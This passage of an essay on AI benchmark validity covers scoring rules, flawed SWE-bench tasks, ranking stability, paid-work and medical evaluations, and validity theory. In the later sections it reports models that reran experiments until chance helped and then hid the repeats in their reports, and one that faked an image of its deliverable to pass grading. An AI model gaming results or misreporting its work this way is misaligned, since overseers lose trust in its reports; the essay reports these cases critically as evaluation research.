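where compute is the amount of calculation used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same compute.

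In the cloze format, θ was small and not statistically significant. In the multiple-choice format it was large, about the same as on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which newer models led by about 7 points. A lead of that size can reverse a comparison. If an older model with a longer training run was 4 points ahead of a newer one in the cloze format, it would be about 3 points behind in multiple choice.

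This is stronger evidence of a method effect than the correlations between benchmarks, because the questions and the right answers stayed the same. It also counts against memorisation as the main explanation. A model that had memorised ARC's answers should have done well in both formats, so it is more likely that the newer models had become better at multiple choice.

### A different scoring rule

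Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew, with scores near zero for all small models and much higher for large ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and its errors on different digits are independent. If only a completely correct answer counts, then

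probability of a mark = p^L

where L is the number of digits. For five-digit answers, as p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model improves at a constant rate, but its score stays near the floor and then shoots up. A rule that gives credit for each correct digit would show the steady improvement.

If p is the same for every digit, the two rules rank models identically, because a higher p always gives a higher p^L. The rankings can differ when models make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two models each answer ten problems with four-digit answers. Model A gets all four digits wrong in one answer and everything else right, so it scores 90% on both digits and answers. Model B gets one digit wrong in each of three answers, so it scores 92.5% on digits but only 70% on answers. Model A is the better choice for someone who needs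 usable totals.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that the scoring rule does not fully explain the jump in scores on MMLU, where smaller models score no better than guessing. When they trained all the models on the same multiple-choice questions before testing them, progress became visible in much smaller models. Many small models apparently had some of the knowledge but had not learned how to answer in that format.

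### Repaired tasks and graders

Benchmarks for AI agents, which run commands or edit files, are particularly easy to get wrong because a program has to determine whether the work succeeded. In 2025 Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published a checklist for such benchmarks. It covers whether a task requires the ability in question, whether the grader's result matches real success, and whether the benchmark's makers report known problems. Zhu and colleagues' examples include τ-bench, a customer service simulation that counted some empty responses as successes.

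SWE-bench Verified still has many faults despite a careful review. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The model changes the code and gets a mark only if the changed code passes every hidden test. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%,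 the tests were too broad and checked for things the description had not asked for.

If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But a model can pass some of them if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included information from the project's release notes about a required parameter. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced details of some original problems or fixes.

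OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The case against the scores is strong, but OpenAI did not report whether removing the flawed problems changes the order of models. The order might stay the same if all the leading models remembered about the same number of fixes.

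Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) did examine how models ranked, in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They had a Claude Opus 4.7 agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. One fault was a wrong answer in the key for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. The key gives a royal palace as the place for which Fra Angelico painted a certain *Annunciation*, but he painted it for a convent in Florence, so a model that recognises the fresco loses the mark.

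Wang and colleagues then recalculated two leaderboards without the faulty tasks. The table shows one pair of systems from each leaderboard. A system is a model plus the software that runs it as an agent.

| Benchmark and system | All tasks | Without major faults | Without major or minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified: Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 74.8% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
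| Terminal-Bench 2: TongAgents with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2% | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2: Terminus-KIRA with Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Every score rose, as expected when tasks that even good solutions fail are removed. Both pairs also changed order, but only when the tasks with minor faults were removed too. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places under either rule, while EPAM's system fell from 5th to 13th and Sonar's rose from 15th to 7th.

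The change of eight places reflects a small difference in scores. After the repair, less than one percentage point separated 4th place from 15th, so a handful of problems could reorder them again. The auditor is also less reliable on minor faults than on major ones. Human reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 major findings sampled from SWE-bench Verified, but with only 63% of minor findings sampled from 12 benchmarks. There is therefore good evidence that faulty tasks lower scores, but weaker evidence that they put the wrong system ahead, at least near the top of SWE-bench Verified. The reversal on Terminal-Bench 2 is harder to attribute to a few problems, because a 5.5-point lead became a 1.5-point deficit.

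### When rankings carry over

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who worked on the comparison of answer formats above, has tried to explain why benchmarks with so many faults have been useful. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview about his new book, reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. Before the book appeared, he outlined its argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings usually did in the years when ImageNet dominated the field. Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

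In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. They matched only ImageNet's size and filled the dataset with noisy material from the web. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on the new data, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

In that experiment, every design was trained on the same data, so none was better prepared for the test. Developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret. Some include multiple-choice questions, or select data by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores. Hardt and his colleagues call this training on the test task, and they distinguish it from training on the test's own questions, which is cheating. The benchmark then resembles a treatment-inherent measure in education, because only some of the models were trained for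 it. Hardt expects rankings to become unreliable then, and proposes giving every model the same relevant training before the test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by deliberately creating unequal preparation. They trained copies of pre-November 2023 models on material similar to the test. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models' leads over older ones with the same compute (7.3 and 19.1). When the team gave originals and copies the same further training, both gaps shrank to 0.6 points. The newer models' leads likewise shrank to 0.5 points. Preparation alone can therefore produce a lead as large as the newer models had.

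A larger study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on each benchmark's own training set. The training raised the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings from 0.51 to 0.74. By the formula used earlier, (1 − τ) ÷ 2, the share of model pairs that change order between benchmarks fell from about 25% to 13%. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, it fell from 22% to 9%.

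One objection is that the extra training may erase real differences. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare models for GSM8K, which could teach a weak model some mathematics as well as the format. If so, the newer models may really have been better at mathematics before the older ones caught up.

Wang and Heckel's experiment partly answers this, because they gave the models almost nothing to learn from. Each model practised on a single problem with a known answer. It then practised on the benchmark's questions without the answers, and was rewarded for agreeing with whichever answer it gave most often. Before this practice, models that developers had trained for mathematics led the base model they came from by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of them. Since nobody had shown the base model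 how to solve the problems, it must already have had much of the ability. Scores were nearly as high on questions held back from practice, so the models had not just adapted to the questions they practised on.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept a consistent lead after equal practice. Equal practice therefore does not erase every difference between models, which makes it a more credible way to separate familiarity with the test from ability.

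The adjusted rankings may still be less informative than their agreement suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' data, one dimension accounted for 85% of the variation in scores after the extra training, and it correlated closely with the compute used to train each model. Their models ranged from tiny to 14 billion parameters, so much of the agreement may just reflect model size, as in Kearns's data.

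Hardt points to another reason why rankings of language models are less stable than those of the ImageNet years. Many leaderboards combine several tasks, and adding weak models can then change which strong model comes first. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three tasks. Model A comes 1st, 1st and 2nd, and model B comes 2nd, 2nd and 1st, so A leads with an average of 1.33 against 1.67. Two new models are then added that do poorly on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to 4th on that task and its average becomes 2, which puts B ahead, although the two models and the questions are unchanged.

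Whether equal preparation is fair also depends on who is choosing. Hardt asks whether one would prefer a worse student who prepared well for the exam or a better student who prepared less. A company that plans to train a model further on its own documents should prefer the better student and use the adjusted ranking. A company that will use the model as sold gets no benefit from ability that appears only after more training, so the unadjusted ranking is more relevant to it, provided that the benchmark's tasks and format resemble its own work.

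## Benchmarks compared with paid work and with people using AI

Benchmarks can agree with one another, and rank models in the same order after their questions are reworded, without predicting anything outside a test. Criterion evidence on what users want to know, such as whether a model can do a job for an employer or give a patient advice that helps, is expensive to collect because people have to do the work, judge it, or use the model while researchers watch.

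### Two measures of paid work

In autumn 2025, two teams tried to measure how well AI does work that people pay for, and their headline results differed widely. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, found that the best model was close to the level of experienced professionals. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, found that the best agent failed on more than 97% of projects.

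For GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied their own solutions. For the Remote Labor Index, the researchers mostly bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the original briefs and files. In both cases, people compared the AI's work with the human's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks from 44 occupations, mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | Freelance projects in 23 categories, including video, 3D models, architecture and games |
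| Size | 220 graded tasks | 240 projects |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Instructions | Full context in the prompt | Project brief and input files |
| Graders | Professionals in the same occupation, not told which work was AI's | Trained evaluators, who knew which work was the human's |
| Time per comparison | Over an hour | 11 minutes on average |
| Success | At least as good as the professional's work | As good as the freelancer's work and acceptable to a reasonable client |
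| Best result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

The choice of models explains little of the gap, since GPT-5's win rate was 39.0% on GDPval but 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

The success rules of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are also more similar than they look, since both count a tie with the human as a success. The Remote Labor Index adds that a client must find the work acceptable, but most of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval was usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of that work, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, another 23% as better than the professional's, and most of the rest as acceptable but weaker. If GDPval had counted all acceptable work as a success, GPT-5's score would have risen from about 39% to about 82% (39% + 0.71 × 61%).

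The graders may account for some of the difference, because evaluators who know which version came from AI may judge it more harshly. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, against 71% for GDPval's experts. That comparison means little because almost every project failed, and two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. As better evidence for the grading, two of the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed the AI on. Many failures were also obvious, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

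The gap is probably due mainly to the kind of work tested. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require visual judgement or specialised software, and evaluators described 45.6% of the AI deliverables as poor quality and 35.7% as incomplete. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive charts. The index also excludes content writing and related categories because AI could already do many such projects. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it lowers the score as an estimate of how much remote work AI could do.

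GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or talking to colleagues. Both benchmarks therefore underrepresent paid work, but in partly different ways.

The effects of task length and context are less clear. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell as tasks got longer. But later results from the Remote Labor Index show no fall in success on longer projects. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse. Missing context could explain part of the Remote Labor Index's low scores, although its makers checked that each brief contained enough information to finish the project.

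No experiment has varied these features one at a time. Researchers could start by having the same graders judge both sets of work by the same rule.

### The same benchmarks a year later

The gap grew at first. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that experts rated GPT-5.2's work as at least equal to a professional's in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. The same model completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's update on that benchmark, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

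Scores on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. The update gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The rise shows that the low scores of 2025 did not come from impossible projects or from evaluators who would reject anything made by AI. Higher scores also make the benchmark more useful for comparing models. In 2025 the best agent completed about six projects and GPT-5 about four, so one or two projects could change the order. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is nearly 50 projects, far more than chance would explain.

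Some of the improvement came from better conditions. In the original study, a deliverable cost an average of $2.34 to produce. For the update, the Center for AI Safety gave agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised drafts. It also allowed spending of up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Nobody can say how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models without running the older models under the same conditions.

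Scores also depend on who grades. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge still ranked models in much the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90), so here again the rankings agreed more closely than the scores.

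The newer results do not settle which benchmark gave the better picture of AI in 2025. Fable 5.2's success does not show how much paid work Claude Opus 4.1 could have done a year earlier. Recent GDPval scores also do not always show how models compare with human professionals, which was the original question. Zhu analysed a leaderboard on which economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. That leaderboard reports GDPval as an Elo rating, which ranks models by their results against one another.

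The scoring rule can change which model wins on the same set of office tasks. Anthropic's page gives two scores for AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graded against a list of requirements, but trails by 1785 to 1800 on an Elo rating. The Elo result is close to a tie, because a 15-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 52% of comparisons.

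A model that scores highly on either benchmark may still not do what a particular employer wants. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. One small research organisation is a narrow sample of employers, but its staff needed these tasks done.

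### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Two evaluations from October 2026 gave different impressions of whether AI can do AI research. In one, a model used computing time more efficiently than human experts. In the other, models failed to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting data for training a model. The model under test describes each experiment, and a separate AI programmer, the same for everyone, writes the code and runs it. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

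The main result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20 hours to reach the same score, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, required the whole research process. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip hours to develop a new way of training a model, without internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement and Fable 5 achieved none.

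Opus 5.5 did not take Epoch AI's test, so this is not a clean reversal. The human standards also differed. TasteVal's experts had a limited budget, and an average of three attempted each task. Epoch AI's standard, SDPO, is a published success, and most ideas that researchers try and abandon are never published. Epoch AI also used only one research problem, while TasteVal used eight.

The tests nevertheless measure different parts of "AI research ability". Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most tuned or combined known methods. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. A researcher can therefore do very well on TasteVal without inventing anything, so Opus 5.5's result is no evidence that it would succeed on Epoch AI's problem.

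TasteVal also gives models a clear measure of progress after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The human baseline came from the easier version, which included the measure, so 0.54 may also understate how the model compares with experts.

Invention may not be the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released after Epoch AI had built its test, apparently remembered the SDPO paper but still did not match the paper's result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked for six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents completed all of the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions.

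Both October evaluations found that the models handled random variation poorly. In one, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then hid or played down the repeats in their reports. In the other, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much its results varied by chance, whereas the best human experts measured this at the start. Anyone who relied on the models' own reports would have overestimated their results.

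### Medical knowledge and medical advice

AI models score well on medical exam questions, but patients don't describe their symptoms in that format. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), an Oxford team led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, reported a trial in which members of the public used the models.

The trial included 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read short descriptions of medical problems, from a set of ten written by doctors. For each problem, they had to name conditions that might explain it and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or a control group who could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

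When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with about 47% for the control group. They were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do. The comparison between AI and the control group therefore reverses depending on whether the test scores the models' own answers or their users' conclusions.

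Transcripts suggest that the loss happened at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, less often than when they had the full description, partly because users left out important details. Many users then omitted the right suggestion from their final answer. A better interface might help with both problems, for instance by asking about missing symptoms and ending with a short list of likely causes. The result therefore does not show that the exam scores mismeasured the models' knowledge.

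The researchers also replaced the human participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than people, and their results predicted people's results poorly. Developers who test medical chatbots only on simulated patients may therefore miss the problem.

The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Participants were also imagining an illness. Someone who is actually ill knows more about their symptoms than a short description contains, but may be more frightened and less careful.

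Researchers can also check a medical benchmark against clinical records, without involving patients. If exam questions about heart failure measure useful clinical skill, for example, models that answer them well should also do well on the records of patients with heart failure. Alaa and colleagues (2025) argued for this kind of check in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They treated benchmarks like psychological tests, compared them with clinical data in small demonstration experiments, and found substantial gaps in validity.

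Checking a model against patient records is more realistic than giving it an exam, but the records are imperfect measures too. A recorded diagnosis may be wrong, and doctors may order a test or enter a code for reasons unrelated to the illness. When the model and the record disagree, either may be wrong. Records also don't show whether a patient would understand the model's advice.

### Programmers' time

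A model can save time even if it often fails, provided that checking its work is quick. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the saving for a professional who lets a model try a task once and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

time with AI = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time needed to review its work, w is its win rate and H is the time the professional would need alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. M is small, so AI saves time only if w is above about 109 ÷ 404, or 27%. GPT-5, with a win rate of 39.0%, would make the professional 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would slow the professional down. If nobody had to check or redo anything, GPT-5 would appear to be 90 times as fast as a person.

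This formula assumes a simple way of working, and people may use AI differently. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the effect directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. On those tasks, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

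Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). A study that relied on a questionnaire would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that measured time.

The programmers were wrong about the time, though they may have been reporting something real, such as feeling less tired. The finding also applies to a narrow group of programmers who knew their projects very well and so had less to gain from help than a newcomer might. The AI tools also improved soon afterward.

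METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Both 95% intervals included zero. The true time savings may also be larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial would miss the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

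One way around this problem is to give every participant AI and vary the model. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task, and because it has no group without AI, it cannot show how much time either model saves compared with working without one.

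Even a clear saving in time would not show whether programmers were learning, just as pupils' practice scores with a chatbot did not.

### Passing tests and being accepted

SWE-bench Verified requires only that a code change pass its hidden tests. The people who maintain a program also want other things, such as clear code that fits the rest of the project and does not cause problems elsewhere in it.

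For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a program, and decide whether they would accept them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed SWE-bench's tests. After METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions, their acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's scores.

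METR could estimate that inconsistency because the maintainers also reviewed the original human-written solutions without knowing where they came from. The projects had adopted all of these solutions, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Standards may have changed since then, or maintainers may disagree about what to accept. Without this check, METR would have blamed the AI for rejections that a human programmer would also have received.

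The agents also had only one attempt. Human programmers usually receive comments on a proposed change and revise it, and an agent might fix many of its faults if a maintainer pointed them out. The low acceptance rates may therefore partly reflect how the agents were used.

The unfair tests that OpenAI found in its audit make scores too low. METR's results show that tests also pass code that maintainers would not want, which makes scores too high as a measure of usable work. Fixing only the unfair tests would raise the models' scores and could widen the gap between those scores and the share of code that maintainers would accept.

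## How to choose, build and report a measure

Anyone who builds a test, or picks one to decide a comparison, needs to know what would show that it measures its construct. Theorists have given three main answers, and each requires different evidence.

### Three accounts of validity

Suppose a team builds a benchmark in which AI models read a pupil's faulty solution to an equation and explain the mistake. The team says the benchmark measures skill at explaining algebra errors.

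On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the team should work out how this skill relates to other skills and to things people can observe, then check whether the scores follow that pattern. The construct gets its meaning from this network of relations, which can change as results come in. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who builds an intelligence test from seven tasks. Four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, form a cluster of correlated scores, and the other three, including reaction time, fall outside it. The researcher decides that intelligence is skill with words, but has to revise that definition when a block puzzle explained entirely in mime turns out to belong to the cluster.

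The strongest objection to this account is that correlations can fit the network for the wrong reason. For example, young children's height would pass several checks as a measure of their vocabulary, because both increase with age.

Messick and, later, Michael Kane developed an argument-based account of validity, in which a team writes down every step from the test answers to the decision and tests the weakest ones. For a test of how well a model explains mistakes, the steps are that the model's score represents its score on other items of the same kind, that this score represents how well it explains mistakes to real pupils, and that good explanations help pupils learn. The team does not have to settle what the skill ultimately is.

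Defining validity as the strength of the evidence for an interpretation makes it depend on what people believe at the time. *The end of construct validity* gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. Under this definition, measures of phlogiston were valid until chemists refuted the theory, although phlogiston never existed. A defender can answer that people may be justified and still be wrong, but someone who buys a test wants to know whether it measures anything, not just whether its makers had good reason to think so. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. For example, a spelling test may measure spelling well but be a poor way to choose nurses.

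In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a simpler, causal account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because heat makes mercury expand. Learning words does not make a child taller, so a tape measure is not a valid test of vocabulary.

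It is hard to show that the attribute exists. Nobody has found a single thing in people's heads that corresponds to "mathematical reasoning", and it is even less clear what to look for in a language model. A useful composite such as the Apgar score may not measure any single attribute.

*A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) separates whether a measure tracks its construct from whether the construct is legitimate, two questions that these disputes often mix. Phlogiston was not a legitimate construct, however carefully chemists built their instruments. In another paper, Borsboom and colleagues distinguish what it means for a test to be valid from how to find out whether it is. A team can therefore accept the causal definition of validity and still use correlations as evidence.

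The table shows what each account would ask of the team with the algebra benchmark.

| Account | What the team should do | A result that would count against the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Predict which other scores should rise with these scores, then test many models | Scores follow general ability more closely than they follow other tests of explaining errors |
| Argument | List the steps from answers to decision and test the weakest | Models with higher scores do not help pupils more |
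| Causal | Study how models produce their answers, and change the skill to see whether scores move | Practice with the answer format raises scores as much as practice with pupils' errors |

### Does a language model benchmark need a network?

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers who attribute reasoning or similar capabilities to language models should follow Cronbach and Meehl. Researchers would start with an established theory of human abilities, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. They would write a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then check that this score rises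 with working memory but is unrelated to emotional intelligence, as the theory predicts.

Freiesleben prefers the network account to the causal one because the network account does not require anyone to show that reasoning exists inside a model. Researchers studying the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling where Paris is or adding numbers. This is a good reason not to demand proof of a reasoning mechanism, but a weaker reason to rely on correlations, since AI researchers can experiment on models far more freely than psychologists can on people. For example, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave old and new models the same preparation and showed that preparation could account for the newer models' lead, something they could not have shown with a table of correlations.

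Cronbach and Meehl also wanted measures to be tested by experiment. They cite Harold Gulliksen's rule that a test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises test scores but not performance at school. By the same rule, an AI benchmark is a poor measure if training on its format raises the score without improving the work that the benchmark is meant to represent.

Freiesleben's case against the argument-based account is stronger. A team cannot learn what reasoning consists of from a list of inferences, and Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. But this objection applies only to claims about constructs. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that many users care about a criterion, something they can measure directly. If a model's score on math olympiad problems reliably predicts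 its score on textbook linear algebra exercises, a user who needs only the exercises done can rely on the prediction without deciding what either test measures.

Freiesleben also notes that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running another benchmark on the same models is easy. However, extra benchmarks don't increase the number of models, which limits how precisely the correlation between two benchmarks can be estimated. With 50 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.68. Related models provide less information, so the uncertainty is greater.

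The hardest case is a result that contradicts a theory of human abilities. Some studies suggest that language models reason well but have poor working memory. The benchmarks may be faulty, or the theory may not fit models. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often doubt the benchmarks first, which is sensible while so many contain errors. But a team that revises its benchmarks whenever the results differ from people's will eventually get human-looking results, whatever the models are like. A safer rule would be to change a benchmark only when reviewers can identify a fault in its items or scoring, and otherwise to count the result against the theory.

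### Building a benchmark

**Defining the construct and its parts.** Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that AI researchers often jump from a broad idea to a set of questions. They recommend first writing an explicit definition that connects the idea to things people can observe. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might define it by a list of patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and count how often each occurs. People who cannot read the scoring code can still criticise the list. Disabled people might object that it leaves out calling them "inspirational".

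For the algebra benchmark, a good explanation might identify the first wrong step, show why it is wrong, use words a 13-year-old understands, and leave the pupil to finish the problem. The team should score these four parts separately and state what the measure excludes, such as geometry and encouragement.

**A measure should have a written task specification.** *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* (Chouldechova et al., 2024) offers a template in which a test measures the amount of a concept in a population of instances. Here the population might be a model's replies to the mistakes that 13-year-olds make in linear equations, and the amount the share of replies with a good explanation. The specification then lists the types of equation, the kinds of mistake and the number of items for each combination.

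**Sampling items to fit the specification.** The team could collect pupils' written work and sample mistakes of each kind at random, instead of using the easiest examples to find. If sign errors are 40% of real mistakes but only 20% of the items, each sign-error item should count double when estimating the model's performance on real work. Bean and colleagues point out that a small, well-designed set of items can be more valid than a large one.

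**Vary the format.** Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe a model's result on one item roughly as

result = ability on the item + effect of the wording + random error

Random error averages out over many items, but the effect of wording may not, because the same few people usually write all the items in a similar style. If that style lowers a model's score by 3 points, the score will still be 3 points too low after adding another thousand items in the same style. The team can ask several writers to word each item differently, and can also put some items in another format, such as asking the model to mark the wrong step.

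**The choice of scoring method affects what a score means.** A plain average treats every item as equally informative, while item response theory gives more credit for some items than others. Cognitive diagnostic models estimate separate skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer may mean that either skill is missing.

Jo and Wilson applied several such methods to the same answers from seven open-source models. In one analysis, they assumed that recommending films depended on social reasoning, so poor recommendations lowered the estimates of that skill. When they assumed that the task also required world knowledge, the estimates were markedly higher. The answers had not changed, so the conclusion about social reasoning depended partly on which skills the researchers included.

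**Before collecting data, the team should write down which tests it expects to agree.** For example, scores on the algebra benchmark should correlate more strongly with teachers' ratings of the same models' explanations than with reply length. A multitrait-multimethod matrix would help separate the effect of the skill from that of the format. Some predictions concern single items. A model should not do better on an equation just because its numbers are common in the training data, but Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that scores on mathematical tasks do depend on how often particular numbers appear there.

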